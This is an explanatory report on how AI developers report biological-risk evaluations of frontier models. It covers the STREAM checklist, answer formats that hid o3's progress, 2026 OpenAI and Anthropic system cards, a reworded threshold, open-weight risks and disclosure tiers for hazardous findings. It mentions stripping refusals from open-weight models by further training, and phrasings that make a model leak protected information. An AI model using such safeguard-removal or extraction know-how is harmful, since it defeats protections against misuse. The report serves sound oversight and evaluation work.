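| Gemini 2.5 Pro | SecureBio's virology test and, separately, a public set of questions on hazardous knowledge (the report's joint best results) | 5 of 19 (26%) |

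The totals vary because some criteria do not apply to some tests. The maximum of 23 covers a different set of criteria from the standard's 23 for each benchmark, because Reed and colleagues apparently counted alternative criteria once and included the five that apply to the whole report.

Each developer disclosed some things that the others did not. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one benchmark in the three reports, and 16 were met in full or in part. Developers could therefore improve their reports a good deal by copying one another.

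Without human scores, Google DeepMind's chart in the Gemini report showed only that Gemini 2.5 Pro did somewhat better than earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores to the chart, the model was ahead of experts on three tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is unequal because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

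None of the reports met any of the remaining seven criteria, even in part. Among other things, they lacked sample questions, full accounts of elicitation, and the conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Developers may have feared that sample questions would reveal something dangerous or end up in the training data of future models. Reed and colleagues reply that a developer can black out the sensitive parts, and that publishing one question does little to contaminate a benchmark. As for the conditions, Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks but had not explained what combination of results would raise or lower its assessment.

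The same report can look much better under a looser standard. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with a "high level of detail" on Claude Opus 4. Both assessments are fair, because Anthropic reported more than most of its competitors, but even its best-documented benchmark met fewer than half of the applicable criteria.

These grades and the models are now out of date. As of December 2026, the first version of STREAM still appears to be the latest, and nobody seems to have published a similar grading of newer reports. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and SecureBio's 2026 assessment of an unreleased model gives some support for this. It specifies the model's version and reasoning setting, describes the answer formats and adjusts other models' scores for refusals.

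### How an answer format hid progress

Reed and colleagues' clearest example comes from that virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59%, so a reader would conclude that o3 was no better at troubleshooting virology experiments. But when SecureBio tested both models in the format it recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

OpenAI had used a single-answer format, in which a model picks one correct answer from a list. In SecureBio's format, a model has to identify all the correct answers, which can turn a small difference in knowledge into a clear difference in scores. Suppose that each question contains five statements, that a model has to judge all five correctly, and that its errors are independent. A model that judges each statement correctly 81% of the time will get about 35% of the questions right, and one that does so 85% of the time will get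 about 44%. In the single-answer format, a model may need to recognise only one true statement, so knowing more about the others may not help. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier, single-answer test may have reached its ceiling.

OpenAI disclosed that it used the single-answer format but did not explain how this choice might affect the scores. It could not have discussed SecureBio's recommended format, which came out after the o3 report. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, so the format may not account for the whole change. But the gap in the harder format is unlikely to be due to chance. If both models answered all 322 questions, two equally capable models would differ by nine points or more only about one time in 50.

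The choice of format can affect a safety decision, because a developer that sees no improvement over an older model may skip the slower and more realistic tests. The easier format can also exaggerate a model's lead over people. Specialists averaged 22.1% in the harder format, about half of o3's score in that format. Comparing their average with o3's 59% in the easier format would make it seem that o3 had done 2.7 times as well. STREAM addresses both problems by requiring developers to explain any change to a benchmark's recommended method and, for full credit, any important difference between the human and AI versions of a test.

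### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM has little on the independence of the people who run a test. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record of such context for AI evaluations of any kind. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer selected and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

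Suppose a developer hires an evaluator, gives it ten days with the model and keeps the right to veto its report. The developer could satisfy STREAM without disclosing the veto, but an honest audit card would include it. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that evaluators and developers seldom disclosed such terms. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.86 across all topics, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes selection and payment. None of the 20 reports specified what would make its results obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

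Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built *Evaluation Cards*, an EvalEval Coalition website that gathers published results automatically, so developers do not have to fill in another form. For each result, the site shows whether the settings needed to rerun the test are available, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different set-ups or organisations agree. It assigns no grades or pass marks. It leaves a cell empty where a developer has published no score, and it lists undisclosed details alongside disclosed ones.

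*EvalCards*, a separate proposal with a similar name, adds a way to challenge a developer's claims, with a named team responsible for replying and a published timetable for decisions.

Ghosh and colleagues' database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from all areas of AI. At least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing for 96.5% of the results. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 52% of those their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. Some of the missing settings may exist in documents that the software did not read, so the 96.5% figure may overstate how much developers withhold. The disagreements are harder to dismiss and suggest that a single reported score deserves some caution.

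Evaluation Cards would suit the o3 example well because the site is designed to flag large differences between set-ups. But it relies on what developers and others have already published, and it cannot supply a sample question that a company kept private or the reasoning behind a release, both of which STREAM requires.

### Objections to checklists

A checklist may encourage developers to write longer reports that are no more informative. A report on six benchmarks would have to meet roughly 100 STREAM criteria, and some system cards already run to hundreds of pages. McCaslin and colleagues tried to discourage padding by removing items of doubtful value and replacing vague questions with specific ones. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. They also provide a three-page template in which developers can state shared details once.

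Another weakness of the scoring is that every criterion carries the same weight. A developer gets the same credit for stating the number of questions as for fully explaining its elicitation, although the explanation is harder to provide and usually more informative. A reader therefore learns more from seeing which criteria a report misses than from its total score.

The extra work is a more serious objection, because companies often finish these reports under commercial pressure. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to add little to the work a rigorous evaluation already involves. A developer can earn credit, for instance, by explaining why a human baseline was too expensive. Other researchers doubt that evaluators will have the time. Staufer and colleagues concede that detailed reporting may be difficult for small organisations, and Ghosh and colleagues argue that checklists are burdensome, duplicate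 work and have seen little use. A shorter list might be easier to adopt. *Frontier Lag* (2026) proposes seven items, centred on elicitation, that existing reporting guidelines could absorb with little effort.

Much of the detail could also wait until after release. Developers already revise their system cards, and they could later add the graders' qualifications or how they recruited participants without weakening the evidence. But a statement of which results would have changed their decision is convincing only if they wrote it before the test. This statement takes only a few lines, but none of the three reports from 2025 met the criterion.

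A developer can satisfy a checklist with a poor test, but disclosure makes poor tests easier to expose. Ho and Berg could question Anthropic's fivefold threshold only because the company had published it along with the scores. Somebody still has to scrutinize the tests, and guidance on designing good ones has to come from outside the checklist. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has drafted such guidance for automated benchmarks, according to Executive Gov, a news site. Outsiders also cannot easily verify some statements, such as a claim that nobody on the safety team disagreed. McCaslin and colleagues admit that readers often won't be able to tell when a developer has left out something it should have included.

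A report could earn full marks and still have only part of a complete biology section. McCaslin and colleagues offer preliminary advice on reporting uplift studies, such as explaining how the researchers defined a novice, what training in AI tools participants received, and how the researchers kept the comparison group from using AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is devoted to such trials. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report their safeguards' results on shared benchmarks, including how often the safeguards wrongly flag harmless requests.

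A reporting standard also doesn't help when a company publishes no report. Reed and colleagues found that some companies had published no report on their flagship model, or had published too little about chemical and biological tests to compare with STREAM. Even a company that usually publishes reports may not report on every version of a model. According to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, a forum post, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro with a system card that covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

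## What developers publish about biology in 2026

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models eight days apart, each with a system card. Both companies concluded that their model fell short of the upper biological threshold, which mainly concerns new weapons. OpenAI sets markers for its main tests and counts how many a model exceeds, while Anthropic weighs several kinds of evidence and makes an overall judgement. Outsiders can more easily check a count and tell what would have changed the result, but a count leaves out whatever the tests fail to measure, which an overall judgement can include.

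### How OpenAI counts

*GPT-5.6* (2026), which OpenAI issued on 6 August for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, shows the company's method most clearly. The method starts from a hypothesis about what stops an attacker. For the High threshold, which concerns novices and known threats, OpenAI supposes that a main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It tests those skills with two multiple-choice and two open-ended tests. Each model exceeded OpenAI's marker on three of the four, so OpenAI treats both models as High. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI supposes that an important obstacle is designing new pathogens, so it tests how well a model can predict or design the behaviour of proteins and DNA. Neither model exceeded a marker on those tests.

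Because OpenAI states its hypotheses, readers can dispute them. Jia and colleagues, who think the simplest routes to misuse need only basic manual skills, might object that the four High tests measure an obstacle many attackers would never face. Readers can also see that the rating provides little information about chemistry, because all seven tests OpenAI lists for its combined biology and chemistry category are biological. OpenAI prioritizes biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results to rate the whole category.

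OpenAI reports that the models exceeded the markers on neither of two tests for the Critical threshold, but it lists three tests for that threshold. Perhaps one of the three has no marker, or perhaps the text and the list come from different drafts. The conclusion may well be the same either way, but readers cannot tell which test the count leaves out.

For o3, OpenAI used a single-answer version of SecureBio's virology test, which hid the model's progress. It now uses the format SecureBio prefers and cites SecureBio's study of 36 virology experts for comparison.

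It also reports the reasoning setting. OpenAI ran the capability tests at maximum effort and the safety tests at the lowest setting available to users, since most people use the model that way. It calls the capability results an upper bound in one place and a lower bound in another. Both descriptions make sense, because maximum effort should give the best result among the available settings, but better prompts, tools or further training could still improve on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July for the original versions, goes further by plotting performance at different levels of effort, so readers can see how much a score depends on the setting.

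### New tests without markers

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November and covers two models, Astra and Sol. OpenAI rated both High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The card again divides the biological tests into three groups, one for High, one for Critical and one that OpenAI calls informational. The biology results are also easier to find, since they begin on page 7. The September card for GPT-6 Astra put the assessment of dangerous capabilities after page 70, behind chapters on health, hallucinations and alignment.

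The biosecurity evaluations in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card run to page 22. Several were new to Turner, whose blog post *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of them. In one test, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. This largely solves the problem of leaked answers, but 21 results make a small test. If the model made one prediction per result and got 14 right, it would score 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 83%.

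In another test, the model has to invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology. OpenAI grades a method's accuracy separately from its novelty, since a model could score well on accuracy by applying a standard technique. The company tests creativity because a creative model might lead to dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee.

The outside evaluator Sequitur Research ran a third test, which simulated several weeks of laboratory work on harmless stand-in organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, without human guidance once a run had started. The simulated laboratory was advanced and well equipped, so a good score would be better evidence that the model could help a well-funded institution than that it could help a novice at home.

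OpenAI acknowledges that it does "not yet have an indicative threshold" for the laboratory simulation. Until it sets one, even a very high score has no defined effect on the rating. There is still a reasonable case for publishing such tests, because a developer needs experience with a test before it can set a sensible threshold, and early results give outsiders a chance to comment. However, the tests with thresholds are the older ones, some of which are nearly too easy for strong models, while the tests closer to real research do not yet affect the rating.

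### One verdict, no findings

OpenAI also tried a new form of expert red-teaming on GPT-6.2 Astra. It invited two specialists in pandemic science to question a version of the model that lacked the usual refusals and see whether it would produce sensitive, non-public information about existing or new threats. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. OpenAI withheld the specific findings because publishing them could draw attention to harmful ideas. It quoted the specialists' overall verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into new threats.

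OpenAI has good reason to withhold the details, and an outright ban on such summaries would leave the public with less information. Still, readers have to take the verdict on trust. OpenAI could describe the number of sessions, the time the specialists had and the scale they used without revealing any of the ideas. The specialists used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for ideas. But OpenAI's Critical threshold covers, among other things, whether a model could enable an expert to develop a new threat, and an expert would know better what to ask. Weak results from vague prompts are therefore only modest evidence that the model falls short of Critical.

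Readers can compare OpenAI's account in the rest of the biology section with an outside one, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which describes tests from the three weeks before release.

### How Anthropic judges

Anthropic still offers its most capable model both as Fable, which is open to everyone, and as Mythos, which has looser biological safeguards. It has widened access to Mythos since June. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for it through a verification programme. As more people use Mythos, it matters more whether Anthropic has judged the model's abilities correctly.

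A Fable system card can describe more ability than the general public gets. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, but that it passed dual-use requests, including those in virology and toxicology, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic conceded that this made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Readers who want to know what help the public could get with a dual-use question would therefore also have to read the system card for Opus 5.

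The evidence on Mythos 5.2 includes an exercise in which teams used the model on two difficult research scenarios. One concerned viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements, and each had 16 participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, one of his regular commentaries on system cards, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that it would take 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without Mythos 5.2. The corresponding estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 8.4 days.
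- In the virus scenario 13 participants, and in the rare-earth scenario 14, stated that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The best overall came from a team of specialists in the subject.
- The model often cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but that it judges novelty poorly and does not reliably identify which technical details matter.

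The time savings look large, but graders and participants estimated them, and people often misjudge how long a task would have taken them another way. A comparison group without the model would give firmer evidence. The increase from 8.4 to 15 days also depends on what the teams chose to submit, since more ambitious reports take longer to reproduce. The low feasibility scores are reassuring, but teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributes partly to the product and its tools. If those problems held the teams back, the scores understate what the model could do in a better set-up.

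Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, but he objects that Anthropic does not say what higher score would have changed the decision. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened, because each new model does slightly better than the last and each small step looks safe. Anthropic could answer the first objection without giving up its overall judgement. For example, it could state before the next exercise that it would treat a model with a median feasibility score of 6 out of 10 as having reached CB-2 unless other evidence pointed the other way.

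The newest reports compare as follows.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, August update | GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Claude Mythos 5.2, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of test | Benchmarks | Benchmarks, exploratory tests, a laboratory simulation, expert red-teaming | An exercise with teams of participants, among other evidence |
| Points of comparison | A marker for most tests; expert scores on the virology test | Markers for the main tests; none yet for the laboratory simulation | Estimated time without the model; results for an earlier model |
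| Upper threshold | Not reached; no markers exceeded | Not reached | Not reached; no triggering score stated |
| Outside contributors | SecureBio (virology questions) | SecureBio, Sequitur Research, two pandemic specialists | Expert participants |

### A reworded threshold

All these reports state that the upper threshold is unmet, but Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in the summer of 2026. Before then, a Claude model would have reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" capable teams develop such weapons. Now the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for rare experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the change in a section on policy changes since the previous report.

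Going by the wording alone, the new threshold is harder to reach, because a model can give significant help without being able to replace a leading specialist. The results of the exercise with Mythos 5.2 could support opposite conclusions under the two definitions. Saving a team of researchers two or three weeks of work would count as significant help by most people's standards, at least if the same held for weapons research. But a model that cannot tell which details matter cannot replace a leading specialist.

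A critic could also reasonably suspect from the timing that Anthropic changed the threshold because its models were approaching it. In the June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold but found the decision much less clear than for earlier models. It then changed the threshold, and in the September card for Mythos 5.1 it judged that model to be below the new one, with some uncertainty.

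There is also a good argument for the new wording. "Significantly" has no natural scale, and almost any useful research assistant gives experts some significant help, so a threshold based on that word would do little to separate ordinary usefulness from the danger the company had in mind. "Substitute" is easier to test, because a developer could give some teams a specialist and others the model, then compare their work on a harmless problem. Substitution is also closer to a plausible bottleneck, since a well-funded group may be able to buy equipment but fail to recruit one of the few people with the right knowledge.

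The new definition may be better, but the change still breaks the series of judgements. The "not reached" judgements in June and September rest on different definitions, so they do not show that the models' abilities stayed within the same limit. Anthropic deserves credit for announcing the change in a separate section. A developer that rewords a threshold could also judge at least one model under both definitions, so that readers can separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the new model.

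OpenAI's thresholds have the same problem, but it is less visible because the tests change while the wording of the thresholds stays the same. In August, neither of the two Critical markers was exceeded. In September, GPT-6 Astra exceeded none of four. The virology test had 350 questions in August and 322 in September. OpenAI also warns that its scores for older models come from recent versions of those models, so they may differ slightly from the scores published at launch. Anyone drawing a trend line has to check that the questions, format and model version are the same at each point.

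OpenAI handled a similar change more helpfully in its alignment reporting. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted in the change log for GPT-6 Astra that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. Overlapping results like these would be just as useful for biology.

### Updated models and short addenda

One model name can refer to different models at the same time. On 6 August, OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in its coding tool Codex and in ChatGPT Work. OpenAI tells the versions apart by month, so a statement that "GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50%" on some test is ambiguous unless it gives the month.

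OpenAI issued a shorter update for the August versions instead of a full system card. The update gave new test results and referred readers to the July card for details of the safeguards. OpenAI repeated the biological capability tests, which matters more than the length of the document. If it had assumed that the new versions would score like the old ones, nobody outside the company would have known whether they were more capable in biology.

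OpenAI published at least seven system cards, updates and addenda between 9 July and 17 November 2026, or about one every three weeks. They include *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from 26 October. The addendum covers GPT-6.1 Terra, a model with a different name and version number from the one in the original card.

OpenAI's short *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) covers a model for the life sciences, where a reader would most want to know about biological risk. OpenAI lists eight biological tests under its safety framework, compared with seven in the August update. A separate chapter reports what the model can do for medicinal chemistry, genomics and other research. The two chapters measure overlapping skills because an ability such as analysing proteins is both a selling point and a possible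 hazard. OpenAI limits access to trusted users, so the risk depends partly on who passes the checks, as it does with Mythos.

Short addenda let OpenAI report on an update quickly and save regular readers from searching hundreds of familiar pages for the few that changed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) skips the parts of a system card that look as he would expect and concentrates on what is new. If every update needed a full card, developers might be less open about updates or leave minor versions out altogether, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.4 Pro.

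The drawback is that readers have to piece together the complete picture from several documents, each of which lets them compare a model only with the version before it. If a model gained three points on a laboratory test with each of five updates, no single addendum would report a large change, but the model would have gained 15 points since anyone last reviewed the whole argument for its safety. Developers could show the total change by including the scores from the last full card in each addendum, alongside those of the previous version.

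### Open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI run their flagship models on their own servers, and many of the precautions in their reports depend on this. In July OpenAI promised to keep attacking GPT-5.6's safeguards with automated tools after release, and to reproduce, fix and retest any reported weakness. OpenAI can also reserve the most sensitive biological abilities for trusted users, and Anthropic can pass a risky question to a weaker model. If either company finds that it underestimated a model, it can tighten the filters or withdraw access the same day.

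The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Researchers can then inspect the model, hospitals can use it without sending data to a company, and outside evaluators can test it without asking permission. But people who run their own copy do not have to use the developer's filters, and they can train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall these copies, even if it later publishes a correction to its report.

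The report on an open-weight model therefore needs different evidence. A test of the model as released may understate the risk, because refusals lower the score and because a user could add biological knowledge through further training. In a more informative test, the developer would remove the refusals from a copy of the model, train it on relevant biology and measure the result before release. Safeguard evaluations matter less unless they test whether the safeguards survive such changes. Wrongly rating the model as safe is also a more serious error than wrongly rating it as dangerous, because the developer can't reverse a release, whereas unnecessary caution loses it time or customers.

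In mid-2025, Ho and Berg found no biorisk evaluations for four developers, three of which (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral) release open-weight models. Open release does not fully explain the missing evaluations, because Meta had also published the weights of its Llama models and did report biological tests.

A developer might also support an open release by comparing the new model with one that people can already download, as in Reflection's trial of its model Beam against Kimi K3. If the new model helps novices no more than the existing one, releasing it should add little risk. But this argument needs a test that could detect a difference, and in Reflection's trial nearly everyone in both groups scored zero. The argument also weakens with repetition. If each developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one released, freely available models can become much more capable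 without any single release appearing to matter.

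## When publishing a result is itself a risk

OpenAI withheld what its two pandemic specialists found when they questioned GPT-6.2 Astra because the findings could draw attention to harmful ideas. The more familiar worry is that a report might contain instructions. Deleting a few passages helps more with that risk than with the risk of drawing attention to harmful ideas.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

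In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers much more than weapons. A film review that gives away the ending creates a small information hazard, and so does telling a burglar when a family will be on holiday.

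An attention hazard is a type of information hazard in which the harm comes from pointing people to something already known. Suppose a family is planning a surprise party for a grandmother, and the date is on an online family calendar that she never opens. A cousin who warns her not to look at the calendar reveals no detail of the party but may still spoil the surprise.

Bostrom argues that attention matters because a person who wants to do harm has many options and does not know which would work. Defenders who discuss their worst weaknesses in public help that person narrow the search. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

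An attention hazard is harder to remove from a model report than a dangerous detail. A developer can often black out the detail, but a heading, a score or the redaction itself may still show readers where to look.

Some historical evidence suggests that drawing attention to a weapon can encourage others to pursue it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites accounts of two cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that the weapons were useful and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. In both cases, governments drew attention to a whole class of weapons. Most people who might be interested in biological weapons already know about them, so these cases are weaker evidence about the effect of one more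 model report.

### The influenza papers of 2011

Biologists faced a similar choice in 2011 over two papers on how easily bird flu could spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. The US government asked an independent committee, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whether and how the researchers should communicate the results.

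The board first recommended that the papers report their general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to the U.S. government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011). The advice was not binding, but the government agreed with it and began work on a secure way to give researchers with a legitimate need access to the omitted details.

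That secure channel was essential because the journals would consider leaving out data only if the relevant scientists could still get it, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). When the board met again in March 2012, the government still had not found a suitable way to share the data. One obstacle was export-control law, which applies when someone withholds information for security reasons. CTV News reported that the law would have made sharing the redacted data impossible.

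At the March meeting, NSABB (2012) recommended publishing both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both researchers had revised and clarified their papers since the board's earlier review. The board also had new evidence, including a classified security briefing.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term and might help health officials monitor the virus. It also feared that other countries would see redaction as the United States withholding useful health information, which could damage cooperation on pandemics. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper did enable misuse and that its benefits would be slow to arrive. CTV News reported that one member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to keep the redactions.

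The director of the National Institutes of Health endorsed the new recommendation in April, but CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government was at the time using its export-control law to stop Fouchier from submitting the revised paper.

The most useful lesson for AI developers is that partial disclosure needs a working private channel. The board had none, so it had to choose between publishing the details and withholding them from people who could have used them well. It also took up the question late, after Fouchier had presented his work at a conference. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public argument over whether to release something draws attention to it.

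The board later listed four features that might justify restricting a piece of influenza research: misuse could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are inadequate, and a person would need little further information or special skill. It acknowledged that these assessments rest on "informed but subjective judgments". An exact account of how an evaluator obtained dangerous answers from a model might have the fourth feature, but a benchmark score does not, because nobody can learn how to do anything from it.

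### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) presents its member AI companies' early thinking on what to tell the public, what to share within trusted networks and what to keep private. Under its precautionary approach, information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard. The March 2025 version is still the only one on the Forum's *Publications* page.

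Trusted networks include government agencies, researchers, other developers and key suppliers. The private tier covers those who need the information in order to act on it, such as the developer, the evaluator and sometimes a national security agency. A national security agency could therefore receive some information through a trusted network and some privately.

An invented example shows which items belong in which tier. A bakery has a famous cake with a secret recipe, and the developer of an AI model called Wren wants to know whether Wren would help amateurs copy it. The developer gives Wren a published baking quiz, then asks 40 amateurs to bake the cake, half of them with Wren's help. Judges try to tell the copies from the original. Asterisks mark the eight items whose tier, according to the Forum, may depend on the result.

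| Tier | Information | In the Wren evaluation | How the result can change its treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | Can Wren help amateurs copy a secret recipe? | No change |
| Public | Scientific domain | Baking, specifically layer cakes | The developer may leave out the narrower field |
| Public | General methods | A quiz, and a trial with judges | No change |
| Public | Methods for public benchmarks | How the developer ran the published quiz | No change |
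| Public | Results on public benchmarks | Wren answered 81 of 100 questions correctly | No change |
| Public | Participant profile | Adults who bake at home and have never used Wren | The developer may describe them more vaguely |
| Public | Models tested* | Wren, version 2 | The developer may withhold the name |
| Public | Task examples* | A question about an ordinary sponge cake | A hazardous example moves to a more restricted tier |
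| Public | Analysis method* | How the developer compared the two groups | Details that identify a harmful ability move to trusted networks |
| Public | Main findings* | How many copies fooled the judges | The public may learn only the overall level of risk |
| Public | Limitations | Few participants, ordinary home ovens | No change |
| Trusted networks | Full threat model* | Which rival would want the recipe, and what stops it | Mostly private if the possible harm is very great |
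| Trusted networks | Detailed methods | Full instructions and the judges' scoring guide | No change |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis* | The baking step at which Wren helped most | The developer may publish a general version |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements* | The recipe-search tool that the developer gave Wren | The developer may publish the effort spent |
| Private | Specific vulnerabilities* | A phrasing that makes Wren reveal the recipe | Wider sharing after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months |
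| Private | Training data | Cookbooks used to improve Wren's quiz score | The developer may state what it excluded |
| Private | Private datasets | Questions based on the real recipe | Sometimes shared with trusted networks |

If the judges accept five copies from each group of 20, the developer can publish everything in the public tier. Suppose instead that they accept 15 of the copies made with Wren and five of the others, and that the developer has also found the phrasing that makes Wren reveal the recipe. The public report might then contain only the question, the general method, the quiz score, the limitations and a statement that the risk is high. The developer would fix the flaw before describing it to anyone who did not need to know. SecureBio followed that order with GPT-6.2 Astra. It privately reported a weakness in an early version's safeguards, then published a general account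 after OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

The Forum's advice on naming models is hard to apply because some models fit two conflicting recommendations. The Forum recommends naming a model that is already public, despite some added risk, so that outside security experts can help fix the problem. It also recommends against naming a model whose vulnerability could significantly increase biological risk. Developers have even less choice in a system card, which is about a named model, so the only thing they can withhold is the finding.

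A more important disagreement is about how much to disclose about elicitation, which the Forum calls model enhancement. The Forum would share this information within trusted networks but concedes that many experts want it to be public. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treats methods that bring out more dangerous abilities as possibly too sensitive to share, although it considers some research on capability testing to be in everyone's interest. But readers cannot interpret a low score unless they know how hard the evaluator tried. The Forum suggests publishing the number of hours spent or general principles such as the use of tools. If Wren's developer reported that two people had worked for 60 hours and given the model a search tool, a critic could judge whether the attempt was serious without being able to repeat it.

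The Frontier Model Forum now has a channel for sharing sensitive details, which the influenza board lacked. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, its member companies have exchanged information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities under a voluntary agreement announced in March 2025. The Forum plans to include other AI companies and, where needed, to build more channels with governments. But companies that face similar commercial pressures are better at warning each other than at criticising each other's conclusions.

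### Proving a negative in public

Some experts the Forum consulted want developers to disclose more when they conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they conclude that it has one. Details of tests that did not find the ability should give an attacker little to exploit, and outsiders need them to check a conclusion that may justify weaker precautions. If a model has crossed a threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall level of risk.

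This asymmetry makes sense because weak prompting can produce a false negative, which is the more dangerous error. But the first argument assumes the negative result is correct. If the evaluator missed a capability the model has, a full account of the failed attempt could show a more skilled person what to try next.

A larger problem is that readers can learn from what a developer withholds. Suppose one in five models has a certain dangerous ability, and a developer publishes full details when a model lacks it and withholds them when a model has it. Anyone who knows this policy can then identify every dangerous model from the missing details. Even if the developer also withheld details for a quarter of the safe models, perhaps because someone else owned the tests, a model with missing details would have a 50% chance of being dangerous, up from 20% for models overall.

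How much an omission reveals depends on what the developer has already made public. OpenAI rates its strongest models High in biology, so a short biology section reveals little more about them. An omission reveals more when a developer names ten tests but gives scores for only nine, because a reader can guess which ability caused concern. A company that discloses the existence of each redaction, as Anthropic's policy requires, is honest with critics but also shows attackers which passages it considers sensitive.

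Developers could avoid the problem by choosing what to publish before they know the result. If the developer of Wren committed in advance to publishing the main score but never the analysis of individual steps, readers could infer nothing from the missing analysis. But the developer would sometimes have to withhold harmless details and sometimes have to publish an uncomfortable score. This approach also conflicts with the Forum's asterisks, which allow developers to decide afterwards. A reasonable compromise would be to set the categories in advance and allow exceptions only for a specific unfixed vulnerability. For sensitive items, the developer could obtain the third-party attestation that McCaslin and colleagues recommend, using the same kind whether the result was good or bad.

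### The case for withholding

The usual argument for withholding results has five premises, and some are stronger than others.

Publishing a result might attract misuse by giving someone the idea of using a model to do harm, or by helping a person who already has the idea choose a model. But companies have warned about biological misuse for years, and general benchmarks already show which models are strongest. Esvelt's *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* argues that repeating public hazards is still dangerous, because although each repetition may seem nearly harmless, together they put dangerous technical details within everyone's reach. This argument is persuasive for technical details but much less so for scores, because no number of scores adds up to a method.

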